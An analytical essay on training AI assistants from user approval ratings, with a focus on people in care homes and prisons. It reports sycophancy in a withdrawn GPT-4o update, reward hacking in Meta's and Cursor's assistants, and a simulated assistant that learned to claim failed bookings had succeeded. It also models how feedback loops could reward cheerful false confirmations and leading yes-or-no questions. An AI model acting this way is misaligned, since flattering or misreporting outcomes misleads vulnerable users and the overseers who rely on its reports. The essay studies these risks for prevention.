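OpenAI's withdrawn GPT-4o update shows how a company can miss the problem even with millions of users. According to OpenAI, the thumbs data was one of several additions that each looked beneficial alone but together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Before launch, some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. But the company's standard tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it, so OpenAI released it.

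That trial compared the models partly by users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which had also been used in the training. If users give agreeable answers a thumbs-up whether or not the answers are right, they will do so in both the training and the trial, and the trial results will make the error look like an improvement. OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy at that stage. It has since said that it will add one and that concerns about a model's behaviour can block a launch even when the trial results are good.

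OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company's first statement on the episode, attributes the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback. OpenAI promises to give long-term satisfaction more weight. Waiting longer to measure satisfaction would help the man who finds out on Thursday that he is at the optician's, but it would do less for Edith in her nursing home, who might become more satisfied as she came to expect less. OpenAI also called its explanation an early assessment, and it hasn't published a comparison of the same update with and without the thumbs-up and thumbs-down data.

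Meta did publish such a comparison for its hearts. Han and colleagues trained three versions of a model that differed only in how much the predicted chance of a heart counted, then gave each version to real users for at least a million requests:

| Weight on hearts | Change in hearts | Helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 1.53 | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | 1.46 | 2.0% |
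| 0.3 | +28% | 1.28 | 2.8% |

The helpfulness score comes from a second reward model, trained on annotators' choices. The 28% increase is small in absolute terms, at about 28 more hearts per 100,000 replies. The true size of the smaller increase could be anywhere from about 1% to 19%.

The replies became more cheerful. Because people often gave a heart as they said goodbye, both heart-trained models also tended to end conversations. They asked about half as many follow-up questions as the original model. The most heavily trained one sometimes said goodbye repeatedly to a user who was still typing, most often when the user's message was unclear. Han and colleagues didn't look at disability, but people with dementia or an intellectual disability may well write more unclear messages. If so, the assistant would be most likely to say goodbye to the people who most needed it to ask a question.

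Two weaknesses of the heart-predicting model also fit the simulated results. It was poor at distinguishing factual replies from false ones, and it sometimes penalised correct refusals. Han and colleagues therefore trained on helpfulness and safety as well, and regarded the hearts as useful mainly for tone.

A third company, Cursor, makes a program for writing code and updates its models much more often. Its suggestion model changes several times a day, based on which suggestions users accept and reject. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes a similar system for Cursor's coding assistant that can produce a new version every five hours. In a trial with users, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by about 3%, and users kept slightly more of the assistant's edits. Learning from users can work, at least when they are programmers who can run the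 code and see whether it fails.

Even there, the assistant learned to avoid bad ratings. Part of its reward depended on the edits it made, and it received no penalty for code it hadn't written, so it began asking clarifying questions instead of making risky edits. Jackson and colleagues noticed that it was editing less and changed the reward.

### How the loop could run in a care home

The loop starts with a false approval. The Dutch experiment is good evidence that a care worker's presence can produce one. Sabour and colleagues found that people will call an assistant helpful after it gives them bad advice. Nobody has measured how often people in care or custody approve an assistant's failures.

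Next, the approvals change how the assistant reports a failure. Suppose that a clinic's website is broken, so that some bookings fail whatever the assistant does. It can admit this or show a cheerful confirmation. As in the earlier example, residents approve 96% of cheerful failures and 74% of admitted ones. If each new version copies the approved replies in proportion, and *c* is the share of failures that come with a cheerful confirmation, then after update *n*

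$$\frac{c_{n+1}}{1-c_{n+1}}=\frac{0.96}{0.74}\times\frac{c_n}{1-c_n}$$

The ratio of cheerful to admitted failures grows by about 30% with every update. If a quarter of the failures are cheerful to begin with, the result is:

| Updates | Failures with a cheerful confirmation | Failures that residents approve |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25% | 80% |
| 5 | 55% | 86% |
| 10 | 82% | 92% |
| 20 | 98% | 96% |

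Approval keeps rising even though no more bookings succeed. Williams and colleagues demonstrated this with simulated users, training an assistant that learned to claim success when a booking had failed. Han and colleagues showed that training on heart reactions from real users can make an assistant more cheerful, but they did not show that it makes the assistant lie.

If residents approved 96% of both kinds of failure, their feedback wouldn't change the mixture of the two. The assistant wouldn't become more deceptive, but the feedback wouldn't improve it either.

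The assistant could then change its questions. Imagine 100 residents who all want a dentist, and an assistant that guesses this correctly for 60 of them and thinks the other 40 want an optician. It can ask an open question or propose its guess:

| Question | Replies it can act on | Correct bookings | Wrong bookings |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Who do you want to see?" | 60 | 60 | 0 |
| "Shall I book this one for you?" | 90 | 60 | 30 |

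In this example, 40 residents can't answer the open question. When the assistant instead guesses and asks for a yes or no, 30 of the 40 residents given a wrong guess say yes anyway. Both questions lead to 60 correct bookings. But if the training counts every usable reply as a success, the yes-or-no question scores 90 and the open question scores 60, so later versions of the assistant will ask the yes-or-no question more often. This can happen without the assistant planning to exploit anyone, because the training reinforces whatever gets a yes.

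No experiment has shown an assistant learning to ask questions that invite a yes. The closest case is Cursor's assistant, which learned to ask more questions because this avoided penalties for risky edits, not because it gained users' agreement. Meta's assistant asked fewer questions after training, so whether an assistant learns to ask more or fewer depends on what is rewarded.

Assistants that make suggestions unprompted are probably the most exposed to this problem. The one in *Deep Personalization* (2026), which runs on the user's own computer, is trained by scoring each suggestion 1 if the user accepts it and 0 if the user rejects it. *Proactive Service Agents* (2026), a review of such systems, warns that rewarding visible acceptance favours moments when help is easy to accept. For a resident who finds it hard to say no, accepting help is easy at almost any moment.

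A question that invites a yes also undermines the best safeguard, which is comparing what the assistant did with what the person requested. Once the man says yes to "Shall I book the optician?", the log records an optician as his request. Someone who later compares the booking with the request will find that they match and count the booking as a success. The check works only if it uses what he said before the assistant suggested anything.

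Finally, somebody has to notice the problem before it can be corrected. OpenAI took four days to begin withdrawing its update, after watching early use and feedback from people who were free to object in public. Cursor noticed a sharp fall in edits. In a supported-living home, the problem may go unnoticed because residents may never complain, the approval rate may be rising, and the log may show that every resident got what he agreed to.

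## Should such feedback train the assistant, and for what?

Keeping residents' approvals out of training is the obvious way to stop this loop, though ratings have other uses, and the harm from a false approval depends on the use. If the man in the supported-living home presses thumbs-up under his optician's appointment, the company could count it as reward for a model that everyone uses, or change a setting for him alone. It could disregard approvals and have a person look into each disapproval. An outside evaluator could collect ratings that the developers never train on. The company could also choose not to use ratings at all.

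| Use | Who a false approval harms | Can the person undo it? | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward for a shared model | Other users, especially those who resemble him | No, once the model has trained on it | How often people like him approve failures, for each kind of task |
| Settings for one person | Him | Yes, if he can find and use a reset | That he makes the same choice again when the options swap places |
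| Disapproval triggers human review | Him, because nobody looks at the failure | Yes, if he can still object later | How many failures a random check finds among the approvals |
| Independent evaluation | Future users, if a poor version passes | No, but the evaluator can repeat the survey | Private ratings, compared with checked outcomes |
| No use | Nobody, since the rating changes nothing | There is nothing to undo | That failures come to light in some other way |

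### What each use risks

A false approval can do the widest damage in a shared model. Hilel and colleagues showed that a small volume of feedback from ordinary users can change what such a model tells everyone. The man also can't take his approval back. The company could retrain the model without his ratings, but only if it had recorded which ones were his, and he would first have to find out that something had gone wrong. To correct for false approvals instead, the company might need thousands of checked failures for each kind of task.

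Storing settings separately for each person limits the damage from deferential feedback to the person who gave it. *Jev-DLC* (Feng, Gan and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that does this and leaves the model itself unchanged. The model proposes a choice, the user accepts it or names a replacement, and the software keeps a summary of that user's choices in at most 324 bytes, about the length of two text messages. Clearing the summary restores the original behaviour. On data adapted from an existing personalisation benchmark, the summaries raised accuracy in predicting users' choices from 39.4% to 44.8%.

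That test supplied the right choice after every mistake, so it didn't measure the effect of polite acceptances. They could matter because the summary counts an accepted choice as a preferred one. In a simplified version with two options, where each count starts at one, a man who politely accepts five long replies multiplies the odds of getting another long one by six. He would then have to reject five long replies to restore the original odds, which he would find hard. A reset would take one press, if he knew about it. It would probably be better for the tablet to show him a long and a short reply every few months and ask which he would keep.

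Learning from such feedback can do harm even when an assistant stores what it learns separately for each person. Kongsilp's simulated shopping assistants each worked for a single user, and several still collapsed after learning from users who politely gave up. What they learned was stored in an add-on to an unchanged model, so deleting the add-on would have restored the original, but somebody would have had to notice the collapse first.

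Human review makes better use of the few complaints residents make. Suppose again that 200 of 1,000 bookings are wrong, and that residents approve 85% of the wrong ones and 95% of the right ones. They would disapprove of 30 wrong bookings and 40 right ones. A reviewer who checked all 70 would find that 43% were wrong, compared with 20% of bookings picked at random. But this would miss the other 170 wrong bookings, so the reviewer should also check a random sample of approvals.

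The reviewer should work outside the home. If the man presses the button to disapprove and his support worker comes to his door to ask what was wrong, he may not press it again.

Residents' approval can shape an assistant through an independent evaluation, even if no one trains on it. This happens if a company tries ten versions with residents and releases the one they approve of most often. That process could favour the most cheerful version, much as the trial of OpenAI's withdrawn update favoured the more agreeable model. An evaluator can reduce this risk by counting wrong bookings as well as signs of approval, and by not giving the developers a score for every version they try.

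Ignoring ratings is safe only if something else reveals the failures. The screen should also not suggest that ratings are used, because a resident who presses a thumbs-down button that isn't connected to anything may believe he has complained and wait for someone to act.

### The case for leaving approvals out

One reason to exclude residents' approvals when training a shared model is that people who approve most failures add almost no information by approving a success. Errors can also accumulate from one update to the next, as they did for some of Kongsilp's assistants.

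These users can't leave, so the company can't rely on a fall in use to show that they dislike the assistant. They may also be unable to refuse to take part in training. Correctional News' *Federal Bureau of Prisons Awards Tablet Contract as Part of Broader Modernization* (2026) reports that the American federal prison service plans to move shop orders, request forms and course registrations from paper to tablets. If the tablets' terms allowed training on users' behaviour, a prisoner who wanted to order soap would have little choice but to accept them.

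Excluding these ratings is hard because the company has to know which users to exclude. It could ignore ratings from tablets sold to care homes, but it would then lose the views of residents who answer frankly, and would still train on ratings from people who use ordinary phones with a carer beside them. Asking every user whether they live in care would mean collecting sensitive information just to discard the ratings of those who do. Ignoring thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings would also achieve little if the company still trained the assistant on what residents say next.

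### What exclusion would cost

An assistant trained only on feedback from people who live independently will suit those people. Adding feedback from a small minority to a shared pool barely helps that minority when most other users want something different. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 users live in care, and that 90% of them prefer short replies but only 30% of the others do. Including the residents raises the share of ratings that favour short replies from 30% to 33%, so a model that uses one style for everyone will still give long replies. Personal settings would help the residents far more.

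A shared model could do better if it recognised residents from how they write and gave short replies only to them. But the assistant in Williams and colleagues' study used the same ability to single out the users who would approve of harmful advice.

Exclusion probably harms residents most where nobody else provides ratings. If a man calls his optician "the eye man", or asks for the same appointment four times because he can't remember whether he has made it, the assistant may never learn what to do from other customers' conversations. Developers need examples from people like him. They don't necessarily need his approval of the result, because they can check whether the assistant booked the right appointment.

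Disability rights offer a different argument against exclusion. Kooijmans opens his thesis with the United Nations Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities, which recognises the right to live in the community "with choices equal to others". He writes that many people with intellectual disabilities depend on carers trained to take over tasks from them, and still can't count on anyone taking their views seriously. If someone can't get others to understand his symptoms, an illness may go unrecognised until it is too late to treat.

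Kooijmans spent almost ten years coaching a council of young residents. Many of its members were aggressive in their group homes, yet they discussed annual plans and budgets with the managers in an orderly way. Anyone who judged them only by their behaviour there would have left them off the council. A developer who drops residents' ratings because such people "just say yes" risks repeating that mistake on a larger scale.

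This is a strong argument for asking people, but it doesn't mean a company must train on every answer. Being heard normally means that somebody who can change things learns what you want. If the man's thumbs-up is just averaged with millions of others, nobody has listened to him in that sense, and he gets no reply. Changing a setting when he asks, or having a reviewer correct his appointment, does more to respect the right that Kooijmans describes. An evaluator who publishes what residents think of the assistant could also give them some influence as a group.

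Kooijmans also says that relatives and carers are good at judging things they can observe, such as what work a person can do, and are better than the person at estimating how often something happened over a long period. But they can't observe the person's thoughts, feelings or pain. By the same reasoning, a developer can check a booking against the request but has to ask the man whether he likes the assistant's voice.

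Excluding everyone in custody would also discard judgements that prisoners have no obvious reason to distort. *Development of artificial intelligence to be started in prisons*, from the Prison and Probation Service of Finland, describes a scheme that began in 2022 with 12 workstations in four prisons. Prisoners read documents about building projects and answer questions to train a company's software, such as whether a document includes an approved building permit. Anyone can check the answers against the documents, and prisoners have nothing to gain by answering deferentially. Euronews (2024) reported that the work was still going on two years later, typically in three-hour sessions.

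About a year into the scheme, the prison service announced in *University of Helsinki starts research on prisoners train artificial intelligence* that all parties were satisfied with it. That claim is hard to check because the parties included the prisoners, and the prison service was speaking for them. The university's researchers planned to talk to the prisoners directly.

### Learning from what happened

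Some researchers think leaving feedback unused is the greater mistake. In their position paper *Deployed Reinforcement Learning should be Continual*, Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026) argue that an assistant that can't be perfect should keep learning as long as it receives a signal of how well it is doing. No training before release can cover every situation it will face, and the world changes afterwards. If a clinic moves or redesigns its booking page, an assistant that can't learn will keep failing in the same way until somebody retrains it.

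They answer the objection that a fixed system is safer because developers can test it thoroughly before release. In their view, a fixed system will either get worse or need people to step in, and both carry risks. They recommend continuous monitoring and a fallback version in case the system misbehaves. This is a fair reply to anyone who assumes a fixed assistant is safe, but it doesn't show that learning from a misleading signal is safer than not learning.

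Behdin and colleagues limit their claim to cases where a signal "exists and can be trusted". But the three questions they suggest for deciding whether a system should keep learning are whether it gets ongoing feedback, whether it deteriorates without intervention, and whether periodic retraining is costly, slow or insufficient. A care-home assistant could easily meet all three conditions while residents approve 85% of its failures. They also count click-through rates and accepted suggestions as reliable feedback. That may be reasonable for programmers, but the reliability of a resident's acceptance is in doubt.

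In one of their main examples, the American taxi app Lyft matches drivers to passengers with a system that has learned continually since 2021 from how its matches turn out, not from anyone's opinion. Lyft reports more than $30 million in extra revenue a year and faster pickups. Before adopting the system everywhere, the company repeatedly switched between methods and compared the results. A care provider could do the same by alternating two versions of an assistant in the same home and counting the wrong bookings under each. The residents would be the same throughout, so differences between homes in how readily residents say yes couldn't distort the comparison.

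*Learning on the Job* (2026) tested learning from verified outcomes on 97 simulated banking tasks. The model's own parameters stayed fixed. After each attempt, the software learned whether the bank's database had ended up in the right state, and the model wrote itself a rule in plain language for next time. In another condition, the software also gave it the correct sequence of actions after a failure. Each task came up four times:

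| Model | Success without memory | Learning from a verdict | Learning from a verdict and a correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 6.4% | 10.3% | 17.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 24.8% | Not tested | 39.7% |

The model could learn without customers approving anything. A correction helped more than a verdict alone, probably because knowing that an action was wrong doesn't show which action was right. When the model failed and received no correction, the system let it record only what to avoid. The same caution would make sense in the supported-living home, where a thumbs-down on the optician doesn't prove that the man wanted a dentist.

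Another advantage of plain-language rules is that a person can read them and delete a bad one. But one assistant can also use rules written by another. Mistral's success rate rose to 28.9% when it used rules written by Claude, and a wrong rule could presumably spread just as easily.

The results come from a company that sells the memory system, and each condition was run only once. The tasks were repeats, so the results don't show that the lessons help with unfamiliar requests. The verdicts were also always right. To get verdicts this reliable, real homes would have to compare each booking with what the resident had asked for before the assistant suggested anything. Where they can do this, whether the booking matched the request is a much better training signal than the resident's approval, and it lets people in care contribute to a shared model without anyone having to decide whether they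 meant their thumbs-up.

### The label "acquiescent"

Correcting for acquiescence risks dismissing wishes that people really hold. Suppose a man says at his annual review that he would like to move to a different home, and the manager replies that the man says yes to everything. That may be an accurate account of how he answers certain questions, but the manager is using it as a reason to ignore a wish, and the man has no obvious way to prove that he meant this one.

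Kooijmans encountered a version of this attitude among colleagues who doubted that young people with cognitive impairments could contribute to policy. He and his fellow coach thought that if staff were getting the wrong answers, they were asking the wrong questions. By that reasoning, a false approval results from a fault in the tablet, and the company should redesign the feedback screen before it adjusts any ratings.

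A company that still wants to adjust approvals could go by measured behaviour instead of diagnosis. It would compare a sample of each user's approvals with what actually happened, and give less weight to approvals from anyone who often approves failures, whether or not that person lives in care. Approvals from a man with an intellectual disability who reliably notices mistakes would keep their full weight. This is fairer than going by diagnosis, and probably more accurate, since IQ was a weak predictor of acquiescence in Ramirez's study.

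It only partly answers the objection, because one person's record is usually too short to judge. If a man has approved four of five wrong bookings, his true rate could be anywhere from about 28% to 99%. Statisticians deal with short records by pulling each person's estimate towards an average, as Raj did with raters' scores, but they have to choose whose average. Suppose a resident has approved only one of five wrong bookings, or 20%, while all users together approve 30% of failures and residents approve 85%. If the company gives his own record half the weight, his estimated rate is 25% using the average for all users and about 53% using the average for residents. Using the residents' average brings the label back and counts against a man who noticed four of five mistakes. Using the average for all users treats him fairly but would make the company too trusting of most other residents.

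Grouping ratings by their circumstances would be better. The Dutch experiment suggests that some people rate more favourably when their care worker is beside them, so a false approval may reflect the worker's presence more than the person's own tendency to agree. The software could estimate one rate of false approval for ratings given beside a worker and another for ratings given alone, without labelling anyone as acquiescent. These rates might also differ by task, since mistakes in a bus timetable are harder to spot than a missing lunch.

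Whatever the company measures, it should discount only the man's approvals and give full weight to his requests, his choices between two replies and his disapprovals. A no from someone who nearly always says yes deserves extra attention. The estimate of how readily he says yes should stay inside the training software, where neither his care worker nor the manager at his review can see it. The adjustment may still affect disabled people more often than others, and the company should measure whether it does. If so, measuring behaviour has made the label more accurate for individuals without removing the inequality between groups.

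### Assistants already in use

Some operators already run AI products in jails and in care for older people, but it is hard to find a clear statement of whether users' approval trains the model. The closest is from ViaPath (2026), a prison technology supplier that runs a careers chatbot in a Kentucky jail holding about 640 people. The company says the chatbot handles around 1,000 sessions a day, averaging eight minutes each, or more than 12 minutes a day per person held there on average. Each session starts with no memory of earlier ones, so the chatbot can't keep personal settings, but the company logs every session "for quality assurance and ongoing improvement". That could mean training a shared model, having staff review complaints, or evaluating the chatbot without training on the results.

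Nine days after announcing the chatbot, ViaPath announced software that scans prisoners' messages to people outside for signs of threats, gang activity or escape plans. The announcement doesn't say that the software scans chatbot sessions, but a prisoner who has heard of both products has good reason to keep his feedback bland.

Another prison supplier, Securus, has trained AI on what prisoners say without asking them to rate anything. Futurism's *Collect Call* reports that the company built models to detect criminal activity from recorded calls. Prison Phone Justice's *An AI Model from Securus Aims to Expand Phone Call Monitoring* reports that one model used seven years of calls from Texas prisons.

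In care for older people, operators more often describe products that adapt to one person. The founder of a care start-up told WTOP, for *AI Care Companions for Seniors* (2026), that such devices learn from a user's responses and adjust to his preferences and daily schedule. Any false approval then mainly affects the person who gave it, but a device's questions can still invite false approval. In the Los Angeles Times' *Robot caregiver helps aging Americans stay in their homes* (2026), a university's trial robot asks a man with dementia at home whether he wants to exercise, and tells him to answer yes or no. He says yes and does the exercises, so his answer may well be sincere, but a robot that learned only from such answers couldn't distinguish a sincere yes from a deferential one.

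The vice president of a nursing home in Shenzhen told Global Times, for *How large is China's companion robot market?*, that the home's robots have improved because they have been "trained in real-world scenarios", which may or may not include learning from residents' reactions. The Straits Times' *Robots to mingle with seniors at care centres in Singapore* describes an evaluation, a six-month study of about 70 people at four care centres. Camera recordings, interviews and surveys will help decide whether the robots stay. The recordings are useful because they can show whether a quiet person started talking, regardless of what she says in the survey.

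Securus will also supply the tablets for the American federal prisons. Correctional News mentions no AI assistant on them, but if the prison service ever added one, the request forms would be a sensible first source of training data. A form that a prisoner fills in before an assistant suggests anything records what he asked for, and someone can later check whether he got it.
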